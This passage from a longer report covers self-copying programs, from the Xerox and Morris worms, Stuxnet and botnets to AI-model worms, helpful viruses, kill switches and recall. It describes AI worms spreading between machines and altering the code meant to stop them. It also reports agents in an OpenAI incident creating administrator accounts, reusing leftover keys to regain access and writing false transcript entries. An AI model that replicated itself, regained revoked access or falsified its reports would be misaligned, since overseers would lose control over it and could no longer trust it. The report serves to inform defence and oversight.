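OpenAI had started every agent that used its message board, so staff could end the runs. The maker of a self-copying program starts only the first copy. Later copies run on machines the maker may not know about, and nobody adds those copies to an inventory.

### The Xerox worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early experiment with self-copying programs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. The centre had more than 100 computers on one network, and many sat idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted a program that could find idle machines, spread its work across them and give them back when people needed them.

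Each worm consisted of *segments*, one per machine. Every segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy and regularly sent its status to all the others. If a segment was silent for too long, the rest treated it as dead and selected one segment to find a replacement. A machine had to accept the program before it could run there. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to disks, so a stray segment could not damage anyone's files. Their worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, telephoned people with wake-up calls, and tested the connections between as many as 120 machines.

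One night, the researchers left a small worm running. In the morning, they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that every new segment crashed as soon as it started. The worm counted only working segments toward its size limit, so it kept looking for more machines and spread through the whole building.

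The researchers could not tell which machines still had live segments, and some machines were in locked rooms. But they had worried about something like this and prepared for it. A separate program sent out a packet that stopped every running segment of the worm, though people still had to restart the 100 dead machines by hand.

A worm could also grow without any corruption. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable, joined by a device called a repeater. If someone disconnects the repeater, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement on another machine. This creates two worms of two segments each, so when the repeater is reconnected, four machines are doing the work of two. Similarly, if a break divides a ten-segment worm into groups of six and four, the six will add four more and the four will add six, making 20 segments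 in total.

Changing how long a segment could stay silent before it was replaced didn't solve this. Worms that reacted to a single lost message replaced segments that were still working, while slower worms sometimes failed to replace lost segments and died out. Shoch and Hupp got better results by adding checks. For example, a segment that kept having trouble receiving messages from the others was programmed to treat itself as the faulty one and shut down.

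They also wrote a *worm watcher*, a program that monitored the network from outside the worm. It logged each segment's changes and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond a set size. After the early trials, the worms ran without trouble, in one case for over a month, until someone deliberately stopped them. But the watcher worked on a network that belonged to the researchers' employer, and a worm's maker has no such view of other people's networks.

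### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a self-copying program dies out or takes over depends mainly on one number, *R*, the average number of new copies that each copy makes. If there is one copy at the start, the average number in generation *n* is *Rⁿ*. When *R* is below 1, the average number of copies ever made, including the first, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

| New copies per copy (*R*) | Average in the 10th generation | Average in the 50th generation | Average number ever made |
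|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | No limit until machines run out |
| 2 | 1,024 | About 10^15 | No limit until machines run out |

If each copy of a program makes an average of *R* new copies, a maker who aims for an *R* of 0.9 and gets 1.1 will have a growing population instead of about ten copies. This small error is easy to make because the maker sets how many machines each copy tries but can only guess what percentage of other people's machines will accept it. If each copy tries 20 machines at random and then stops, *R* is 0.9 when 4.5% of machines accept it (20 × 0.045) and 1.1 when 5.5% do.

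Small tests may not reveal the error. Suppose the number of new copies each copy makes varies randomly around the average (following a Poisson distribution). A program with an *R* of 1.1 that starts from one copy will then die out 82% of the time, because the first few copies happen to make none. If the maker runs five such tests, there is a 38% chance that the program will die out in all five, and the maker could easily conclude that it is safe to release.

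By the same arithmetic, defenders do not have to protect every machine. If *R* is 2, protecting slightly more than half the vulnerable machines brings *R* below 1. If *R* is 1.1, protecting a tenth of them is enough.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet on 2 November 1988. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, according to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

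That required keeping the number of copies on each computer low, so the worm checked whether a computer already had one. Morris feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm ignore the answer one time in seven. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives a slightly different account, based on the program itself, in which one new copy in seven skipped the check altogether. Such a copy was "immortal" because the check was what made surplus copies quit.

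The one-in-seven ratio slowed the worm's growth but did not stop it. If an immortal copy placed seven more copies on computers that already had the worm, on average one of the seven would also be immortal. With the original still running, there would then be two immortal copies, and both could do the same again. With a ratio of one in 70, each doubling would have taken ten times as many placements, but the doubling would have continued.

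Morris expected restarts to clear the extra copies, since people shut down most computers every week or two. By the same arithmetic, restarts would have done so only if the average immortal copy placed fewer than seven others before a restart removed it. The Second Circuit found that he had underestimated how often the worm would reach computers that already had it.

The error became obvious within hours. Seeley records that the worm reached the main computer science machine at the University of Utah at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. At 10:06 the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the copies at 10:20, but by 10:41 new ones had overloaded it again.

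Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, considers the immortal copies the likely main cause of the overload. Seeley points to other causes as well. A copy that had lost the contest to survive could keep working for a long time before it quit, and new copies didn't inherit their parents' lists of infected computers, so they kept attacking the machines the worm had just come from.

Morris had no reliable way of knowing how far the worm had spread. About one copy in 15 was supposed to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a mistake in the code prevented any from being sent. If the purpose was to count copies, receiving 400 bytes would have let Morris estimate that there were about 6,000 copies, give or take 10%. But Spafford and Seeley both think the instruction may have been a decoy to throw suspicion on Berkeley. Even afterwards, nobody had an exact count. Spafford writes of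 thousands of infected computers out of more than 60,000 on the internet, and Seeley of "hundreds or thousands".

Morris also could not stop the worm. Unlike Shoch and Hupp, he had no emergency packet. He called a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions for fighting it. The message arrived almost two days late because administrators, protecting their own systems, had shut down a mail gateway on its route. In early December, other people's computers were still recording break-in attempts by surviving copies.

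### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's makers controlled what their worm did much more tightly than where it spread. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010 and found that it was built to damage equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel made it, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with the Stuxnet worm, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Almost none had anything to do with uranium. Each copy of the worm checked for the particular industrial equipment it was meant to damage, and sabotaged nothing if that equipment was absent. The check didn't depend on any message from the makers, so it kept limiting the harm after the worm had spread far beyond its target.

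The worm also had limits on its spread. On one of its routes between computers, each copy stopped after three infections, and all copies were due to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. But a limit of three still allows an *R* of 3, and other routes had no such limit. A version released in 2010 spread much more widely than the 2009 version.

The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials blamed a programming error for letting the worm out of the plant, but Symantec's evidence suggests a different explanation. Each copy recorded the computers its ancestors had passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. If those organisations were the starting points, the worm was already outside the plant when it began to spread, and much of the wider infection did not depend on an escape from the plant.

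The record of ancestors was useful only to someone who could collect copies. The makers had also set up two servers to receive reports, but many of the computers they cared about had no internet connection. About a month after the discovery, Symantec began monitoring the traffic that infected computers sent to the servers' addresses, and from then on it probably had a better view of the population of copies than the makers did.

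### How botnet operators command their machines

Most criminals who hijack machines want to keep giving them orders. The operator of a *botnet*, a group of hijacked machines, has to decide how to send those orders.

In the simplest botnet design, every machine regularly contacts one central server to report in and get its latest order. If a million machines do this once an hour, the server handles about 280 contacts a second. The operator can see a list of machines and the time each last reported, much as on Fernhill's robot dashboard, and can send different orders to different machines. But if the police seize the server, they get the list and the operator loses every machine at once.

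A *peer-to-peer* botnet has no central server. Each machine keeps a list of some others, and the operator sends an order to a few machines, which pass it on. Seizing any one machine has little effect, but the operator also knows less about the botnet, because no machine has the full list. A program can request each machine's list and contact the machines on it, but it will miss many computers behind home routers that block incoming connections. When the authorities moved against the peer-to-peer botnet GameOver Zeus in 2014, estimates of its size ranged from 500,000 to a million machines.

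The operator's command is also less certain. If each machine passes an order to ten others, the order needs at least six steps to reach a million machines, and usually more because their lists of peers overlap. Machines that are switched off may get it days late. Anyone can join the network and try to issue orders, so the machines usually accept only orders with the operator's digital signature. An operator who loses the signing key can no longer direct any of the machines, though they remain infected.

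Some botnet operators send everyday orders from a central server and keep a peer-to-peer network as a backup. This makes the botnet harder to shut down, but a machine that has switched to the backup no longer appears on the server's list.

### PlugX, a population with no one in charge

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. In 2020, one group's version gained the ability to spread on USB drives. Its copies reported to a single internet address. At some point the operators gave up that address, but the copies went on spreading and trying to contact it.

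In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia bought the address for $7. Each day, 90,000 to 100,000 different internet addresses contacted it, and almost 2.5 million did over six months.

These figures are a poor guide to how many computers had PlugX. On average, each address made contact on about seven days in the six months. That is consistent with about 95,000 computers that each got a new address every week, or with 2.5 million computers that were rarely online. The number could also be higher, since all the computers in an office may share one address.

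Nobody was in a position to govern these copies. The operators had given up the address, and most owners of the infected computers presumably didn't know about the infection. Sekoia could see the copies and could have sent them a command to delete themselves, but it had no authority to change strangers' computers. It left that decision to national authorities, and several later removed copies from computers in their countries.

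PlugX also shows why a central server gives less control over a worm than over an ordinary botnet. Taking over the address let Sekoia command the copies that contacted it, but did not stop the spread, because copies could move to other USB drives without a command. Copies on computers without internet access never contacted the address. Such a worm can last for years with nobody directing it, as long as it infects about as many new computers as it loses to repairs and replacement.

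### Worms that use AI models

The programs described so far could do only what their makers had written into them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm in which a language model chooses how to proceed on each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines.

On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It spread through 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. About 20 machines in five generations corresponds to an *R* of about 1.5 new copies per copy. The worm sometimes used weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended.

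The model was freely available and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Copies of the worm on machines with such a processor ran the model themselves and did the reasoning for copies on weaker machines, so no AI company could cut the worm off by closing an account. Guan and colleagues also note that no single machine controlled the worm, so removing one would not have stopped the spread.

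In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether a similar worm could run on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they conclude that small models may be only months away from this. Their work included three main experiments.

In the first, they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (word-pieces) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. This showed that the boxes could run the model, but not that a model could install itself on them, because people had set them up.

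The second tested installation. A model with nine billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

The third put the steps together on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only freely available model tested that could do so. Smaller ones completed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order. In the fifth trial, GLM-5.2 reached seven devices, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (量子位, 2026). With only five trials, its true rate of complete success could be from about 28% to 99%.

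Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become two million in about nine weeks. By comparison, the Morris worm overwhelmed computers across the United States in one night.

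Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet made up mostly of cheap TV boxes, contains roughly two million devices. If an AI worm took over that many, their combined computing power would equal only about 40 high-end Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. Kimwolf also supports the view of Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that the threat is "less novel than it seems", since criminals didn't need a language model to hijack those devices. A model would let a worm deal with devices that its maker had never considered.

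### What the laboratory tests leave unproved

The researchers made both networks easy to enter. Guan and colleagues placed common weaknesses on the machines beforehand. In the GLM-5.2 trials, the target devices required no password. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the Anthropic experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer also objected that the researchers launched the AI programs with their own software and explicitly instructed them to spread.

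These objections are fair, and the researchers accept much of the criticism. Their paper describes the results as an upper bound and states, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton notes. According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 installed a different model on the devices, one with eight billion parameters, so the trials also don't show that a model small enough for such a device can repeat the whole process from there.

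The easy conditions matter because spread is sensitive to *R*. The worm tested by Guan and colleagues had an *R* of about 1.5 on a network full of known weaknesses. If a real network had a third fewer machines it could enter, *R* would fall to about 1, and the worm might well die out. But they deliberately left out any means of hiding and other improvements that would have made the worm more dangerous, and a criminal might include them.

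The tests also can't show how well a worm would do against people trying to stop it. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly argues that the outcome of an earlier self-replication study by the research group Palisade might look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". An AI worm has to move its model as well as its code, and experts say in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

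This argument is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. A compressed model with eight billion parameters takes up four or five gigabytes, about as much as a long film. A company might notice one TV box sending that much data to another, but most families would not. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect such transfers, since these devices don't normally communicate with each other. Providers would have to look for them, and no experiment has yet measured how many they would catch.

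### What a maker could still know or direct

The maker of an ordinary worm knows what each copy can do, and anyone who captures one can find out. Within two days of the Morris worm's release, programmers at MIT and Berkeley had analyzed it and could tell everyone which weaknesses to repair. Someone who captured an AI worm could read its instructions and copy its model, but could not tell from them what the worm would try on the next machine, and neither could its maker.

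*R* can also change as the copies learn. The Morris worm's new copies started without their parents' records, but in one Anthropic experiment that Nolan describes, small models left notes for later copies. The first generation set up a model 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations did so 84% of the time. If nothing else changed, that improvement would nearly double *R*. A worm with an *R* of 0.6 in its first generation, which ought to die out quickly, could reach an *R* of 1.1 if it survived long enough to learn. Its maker could therefore test the first generation thoroughly and still misjudge whether later ones would spread.

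Limits that a maker writes into a program's instructions survive ordinary copying, which preserves a file exactly. But the notes that copies write for each other can change, and agents often drop limits when they summarise their work. Small models may also be less reliable at keeping to limits. When Saxton gave a model with one billion parameters control of three household devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and didn't exist. This was one person's experiment, done in an evening, with a model far smaller than those in Anthropic's tests.

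Losing a limit on copying is especially serious in a program that copies itself, because a copy without the limit makes more copies than one that still has it. Suppose a maker starts with 100 copies and programs each to make one replacement and then stop. The limit holds in 99 of them, so their number stays at 99. One copy loses the limit and makes two replacements, and its descendants do the same. After ten generations, the copies without the limit number 1,024 and make up 91% of the population.

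The maker could have the copies report back, as botnet operators do. But the copies would be describing their own activity, and their reports could be false, like the entries some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts. A missing report would be as hard to interpret as the silence of Fernhill's sixty robots.

Orders would be more reliable if the model had no part in carrying them out. The Xerox packet worked because each segment ran simple code that stopped the program whatever else it was doing. A model that has to read a message from its maker may misunderstand it or take it for a trick. Guan and colleagues built features into their worm to contain its spread and kept it on an isolated network. A built-in expiry date, like Stuxnet's, would work even on machines that no order can reach. But an AI worm that can install software on unfamiliar machines may also be able to alter the code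 meant to stop it. If even one copy did so, its descendants would keep running after the date had passed.

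## Symbiotic programs: useful code that lives in other people's machines

A *symbiotic program* lives inside another system, sometimes unnoticed, and uses that system's processor and memory. Its maker intends it to benefit the host, but it doesn't need the owner's permission to count as symbiotic. For example, if the manufacturer of Fernhill's refrigerators added a program that guards against tampering, the same code would be symbiotic whether the manufacturer asked each family first or told no one.

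### Guards inside routers

The owner of an office router usually can't install antivirus software on it, because the manufacturer provides no way to add programs. In *Defending Embedded Systems with Software Symbiotes*, Cui and Stolfo (2011) instead placed defensive code inside the router's existing software. The name "symbiote" comes from biology, where defensive mutualism is an association between species that helps at least one of them survive, as Cui and Stolfo explain elsewhere.

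Their tool picks many random points in the parts of the router's program that run most often and inserts a diversion at each. When the router reaches a diversion, the symbiote saves the router's place, does a small piece of its own work, and returns control. The symbiote can therefore carry out a long check in small steps without holding up traffic.

The check was a checksum, a number calculated from about 23 megabytes of code that should never change while the router is running. If the number changed, someone had altered the code. The check didn't cover memory that changes in normal use. The whole symbiote took up 1,384 bytes and fitted into unused gaps in the software.

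Cui and Stolfo tested the symbiote on one model of Cisco router with two versions of the operating system. They altered the router's software to imitate a *rootkit* (hidden malicious code) and timed how long the symbiote took to detect the change. At the lowest of four settings it took 56 seconds on average. At the highest it took 0.3 seconds, but used more of the processor. The router kept working even near its maximum load, and they describe the effect on performance as negligible. The symbiote detected every alteration and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers had made the alterations themselves, and the type of checksum they used can't reliably detect changes designed to fool it.

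The symbiote is also hard to find. None of the operating system's own diagnostic tools can reveal it, short of copying out the router's entire memory. Every copy is different, so an attacker who studies one learns little about the rest. The same properties hinder the owner. If Fernhill put symbiotes in its 6,000 robots, it would need 6,000 expected values for attestation instead of twelve, and a new manager who hadn't been told about them would probably never discover them.

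A follow-up, *From Prey to Hunter* (2011), describes turning protected routers into hidden sensors that record real attacks. An owner who agreed to let a program protect a router may not have agreed to let it send reports to someone else.

### Welchia

The Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers on 11 August 2003, and a week later someone released another worm to remove it. Welchia, also called Nachi, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms exploited, and restarted the computer. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* said Welchia would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

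Each copy of Welchia looked for other computers by sending *pings*, short messages that check whether a machine is at an address. Large numbers of copies doing this at once overwhelmed networks, including the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which had about 97,000 users at the time, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet* (2003) reports that the pings used so much of the network's capacity that staff struggled to distribute the software to remove Welchia. Symantec likewise said, in a statement carried by Scoop, that Welchia was preventing administrators of business networks from cleaning up after Blaster.

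Welchia also reached machines that its maker may never have thought of. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, reports that it infected cash machines at two financial institutions, the first confirmed case of malicious code in such machines.

Welchia's maker could see little of what it was doing. Published descriptions of the worm include no way for it to report back or receive orders. Anyone who received its pings could estimate how far it had spread, so the maker probably knew no more than any network administrator did, and could only wait for the worm to delete itself on 1 January.

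The expiry date did work. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected computers, and that the worm removed itself from the rest when they restarted in the new year. This is one network operator's estimate, but he also saw traffic return to normal. The date came four and a half months after the release, too late to help the Navy. It also did not prevent new versions. On 12 February 2004, Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported a Welchia variant that removed a different worm, Mydoom.

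### Wifatch

Wifatch entered home routers, cameras and other devices with weak or default passwords. It removed malware it recognised and shut down Telnet, an old remote login service, leaving a message there that told owners to change their passwords and update their software. Symantec (2015) watched its network for months and saw no malicious actions. But Wifatch also contained back doors that let its makers run other commands carrying their digital signature.

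The makers, who call themselves the White Team, could reach their copies of Wifatch through a peer-to-peer network, but counting the copies was harder. Symantec estimated tens of thousands of devices in 2015, and The Hacker News (2016) later cited a Symantec figure of about 70,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk. Here's why* put the total at more than 100,000 routers over a year. All three figures could be right, because resetting a device removed Wifatch and the device might later become infected again.

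When a device disappeared from the network, the White Team couldn't tell whether its owner had secured it, reset it or thrown it away. They also couldn't easily tell whether owners had read the message. Someone who has never changed a router's default password is unlikely to log in through Telnet and see it.

In October 2015 the White Team published most of the code, but not the signing key, according to SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward*. They agreed that an ethical program should ask before acting, and admitted that theirs had not. They answered "Of course not" to the question of whether owners should trust them, explaining that someone might steal the key or find a bug in the code. They argued that the bandwidth, energy and money they had saved should outweigh the resources they had taken. That may be true, but they couldn't have known, since they had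 no good way to learn what Wifatch had broken.

### Twelve objections to helpful viruses

People had identified most of the potential problems long before either program existed. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev listed twelve objections he had collected from members of an online forum about viruses. The table shows whether each one applies to a program that asks the owner's consent, carries its maker's signature and expires on a set date.

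| Objection | How well consent, a signature and an expiry date answer it |
|---|---|
| The maker can't control where it spreads | Mostly. It runs only where an owner has invited it, and not after the date |
| Antivirus software can't tell good viruses from bad | Mostly. Scanners can check the signature, but the program must also leave other programs' files alone |
| It wastes resources | Partly. The date limits how long the waste lasts, but pings clog a network whether or not its owner agreed to them |
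| The maker can't recall copies with a bug | Partly. Faulty copies stop in the end, but may do harm first |
| It may clash with other software | Partly. The owner can check for known problems before agreeing |
| An ordinary program could do the same job | Not at all |
| It changes people's data without permission | Fully, if the person who agrees has the right to |
| It may void copyright or support agreements | Partly. The owner's consent doesn't bind the software company |
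| An attacker could turn it into a harmful version | Mostly. An altered copy fails the signature check, unless the attacker has the key |
| It gives virus writers an excuse | Hardly. The signature at least shows who is responsible |
| Owners lose trust in their machines | Partly. They also need to see what it does and be able to remove it |
| People dislike anything called a virus | Not at all. Bontchev's advice is to call it something else |

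Welchia had an expiry date and Wifatch had signed commands, but neither asked for the owner's consent, and consent answers more of the objections than those two safeguards do. How a program asks also matters. Bontchev imagines a virus on a hospital computer that stops to request permission just as the computer has to do something urgent for a patient. His own design avoids such requests by having an owner who wants the program publish a signed invitation. The program and the machine check each other's signatures before the program installs itself, and without an invitation it does nothing.

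Bontchev also wanted owners and makers to be able to terminate a program by sending it a signed order, but he didn't include an expiry date. An expiry date suits a program that makes a single repair, as Welchia did, better than one that guards a machine permanently. If a router's symbiote expires, the router loses its protection, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Requiring consent strengthens the objection that an ordinary program could do the same job. If every owner has to request the program, an ordinary download will usually work just as well. Bontchev found few tasks that benefit from self-copying. His best example is an antivirus package that checks each computer logging in to a company's network and offers to install its latest version there. Users who refuse can't use the network. He concedes that most people wouldn't call this a virus. His design meets the objections to viruses largely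 by giving up the uninvited spread that prompted them.

### Removal by court order

Governments have also changed people's computers with a court's permission but without the owners' consent. For example, copies of PlugX, an abandoned spying program, kept contacting an address that the French company Sekoia had bought. In July 2024 France began sending the copies a command to delete themselves, and it shared the method with other countries.

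The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI first tested the command and found that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, authorising the FBI to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed it from about 4,258 computers and networks. According to Courthouse News, the command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and then delete itself.

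Owners typically didn't know that their computers were infected, and the FBI didn't tell them before removing the malware. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* says this was because the FBI was concerned that the hackers might make changes if they found out. The FBI notified owners afterwards through their internet providers.

TechTarget calls such removals common practice for the FBI and the Justice Department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes another court-authorised operation in January 2024, a year before the PlugX announcement. It disrupted a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence.

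These operations avoid several of Bontchev's objections. The FBI's command didn't spread, did one job that the FBI had tested, and had legal authority for a limited time. Wifatch had none of these limits. But even a court-authorised removal can be incomplete. The command couldn't reach a copy of PlugX on an unplugged USB drive, which could later reinfect the same computer.

### Turning an AI worm into a repairer

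Guan and colleagues tested an AI worm that finds weaknesses its makers never listed. People repairing a network need the same ability. They suggest adapting the worm to identify and patch flaws, and recommend that organisations use AI in this way to search their own systems before an attacker does.

They didn't build the repairer, but their results give some idea of how it might perform. The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts and exploited it in 44%. Its most common mistake in looking for flaws was misidentifying them, sometimes by inventing one. Every machine on the test network had at least one real weakness, so the experiment couldn't show how often the worm would invent flaws in a sound machine. A repairer that often did so could cause a lot of damage by making unnecessary changes to working machines.

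An owner would also need to check a repairer's account of its work. Guan and colleagues didn't rely on the worm's logs, because the worm could alter its own code. They used separate software to inspect the machines directly. Fernhill would need to inspect its servers the same way before believing a report that they were all safe.

The repairer has no obvious need to copy itself, because a company can give it access to all of the company's machines. Speed is the best argument for copying, but the worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. CrowdStrike's ordinary update system delivered a faulty update to millions of computers within 78 minutes, and such a system could deliver a repair just as quickly.

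### Two owners, each relying on the other

Even an invited program has two owners in practice. Its maker understands the code, and the machine's owner is affected by what it does. Each may assume the other is watching it.

Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, saw a version of this problem when the Welchia worm reportedly made three quarters of the Navy's network unusable. He thought the incident should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. He added that the Navy had outsourced at least part of the network's operation, and that it was unclear from the news report who was responsible for administering the machines.

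Suppose that a program's maker and the machine's owner miss faults independently, and that each would catch 80% of them if they believed nobody else was looking. If both keep up that rate, together they will miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because they assume the other is watching, and catches only 20%, together they will miss 64%, more than three times what either would have missed alone.

The two also see different things. The maker of a guard program in Fernhill's refrigerators might see that 2,900 of the 3,000 copies are reporting normally, but not that the milk is getting warm. The family notices the milk, but has no reason to suspect a program it may have agreed to two years ago on page nine of a contract. Fernhill, which runs the ordering service, sees neither the reports nor the warm milk.

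Ordinary maintenance can also cause trouble. Cui and Stolfo's symbiote needs the checksum of every approved change to the router's code in advance. If the router's manufacturer issues a change and nobody tells the symbiote's maker, a healthy router will look infected. In their tests, they set the symbiote to halt the router when it found an alteration, so a harmless change could shut down a whole office. If someone replaces the router's software entirely, the symbiote will probably disappear with the old version, and the owner may still believe the router is protected.

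A contract can name who watches the program, who watches the machine and who tells the other about changes. Fernhill could then test the arrangement by switching off the guard program in ten refrigerators at its own offices and timing how long it takes anyone to ask why.

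## Stopping and recalling every copy

Fernhill can easily switch off a guard program in ten refrigerators at its own offices. Removing a faulty program from 3,000 kitchens is much harder, partly because "stopping" a program can mean four things, and an owner may manage one but fail at the rest.

| What the owner does | What it achieves | What can happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a copy | The copy is no longer running | A scheduled job restarts it |
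| Removes its permissions | It can't spend money or open company files | It keeps running and emails customers from an account nobody listed |
| Deletes it | Nobody can restart it from that machine | The 9,000 crates of lettuce it ordered still arrive |
| Undoes its effects | The supplier takes the lettuce back | The copy orders more the next morning |

Permissions can outlast the copies that obtained them. On 19 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on one of its internal models found keys that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending every run of the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

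Governments can also restrict who uses a model without shutting it down. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

An owner may have good reason to keep a copy, because its files can be the best evidence of what it did. When OpenAI took its package store offline on 5 July, staff preserved the stored data. Later they moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. Investigators can still study a model kept this way, but a thief could steal it or an employee could restart it.

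### Stop orders and leases

A *stop order* is a command for machines to halt, like the emergency packet that ended the Xerox worm. It reaches only connected machines. If 97% of Fernhill's 10,000 devices are online, 9,700 stop and 300 keep running. Fernhill can repeat the order, and if half of the devices still offline reconnect each day, about two will still be running after a week. A device that someone has disconnected on purpose may never receive the order.

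Under a *lease*, a device stops unless it keeps receiving renewals from the owner. Suppose each lease lasts ten minutes and each device renews it every five. If Fernhill stops granting renewals, every device that follows its lease halts within ten minutes of its last renewal, even if it is offline.

The drawback is that a broken renewal server can stop the devices just as a deliberate decision would. If the devices keep retrying, a failure of less than five minutes stops none of them, one of seven and a half minutes stops about half, and one of ten minutes stops them all.

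| Situation | Stop order | Ten-minute lease |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill decides to stop everything | 9,700 devices stop at once and 300 keep running | All compliant devices stop within ten minutes |
| 300 devices lose their connection on an ordinary day | They keep working | They stop within ten minutes |
| Fernhill's server fails for an hour | All keep working, but Fernhill can't stop any | All stop |
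| Someone has removed the code that checks for orders or leases | The copy keeps running | The copy keeps running |

Fernhill could use both designs. The order would halt the 9,700 connected devices at once, and the lease would halt the other 300 within ten minutes. Fernhill could also set a different lease length for each kind of machine. A purchasing agent that stops for an hour does little harm, so a ten-minute lease suits it. A refrigerator's ordering program could have a lease of several days.

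Neither design stops a copy that no longer checks, so the check is safer somewhere the copy can't change it. For example, the systems an agent uses can reject its requests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can block the credentials of a single agent or of a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for systems that check with the product, but the block can't affect other systems.

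Another way is to put the lease in the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research group, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests a signal that each data-centre chip must receive every minute to keep running. A copy couldn't escape such a lease by altering its own code. But the Center for a New American Security thinks today's versions need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all advanced AI chips. With a one-minute signal, a short failure at the licensing authority could also stop every data centre that relied on it.

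### OpenAI's recall, 20 to 29 July 2026

OpenAI's staff began ending the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories (storage areas in the package store) that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked new ExploitGym runs, cut off the research environment's outgoing connections and began rebuilding the affected computers.

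By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more *checkpoint* (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

This checkpoint may have been harmless, but it matters because staff had reported the family shut down six days earlier. They could only report on the checkpoints they knew about. A company that searches its records for heavy use will find the busiest copies first and may overlook one that answers a few requests a day. Searching for a model's fingerprint can also miss copies, because even a little further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint.

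An owner can measure how well a recall works but can hardly ever prove that it is complete. Suppose Fernhill starts 40 harmless agents in obscure parts of its systems and asks another team to find and stop everything. If the team finds all 40, Fernhill can be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than about 7% of agents in similar places. Out of 1,000 such agents, about 70 could still be running. To bring the miss rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, Fernhill would need to plant about 3,000 agents, three times as many as it really has, and the team would have to find them all.

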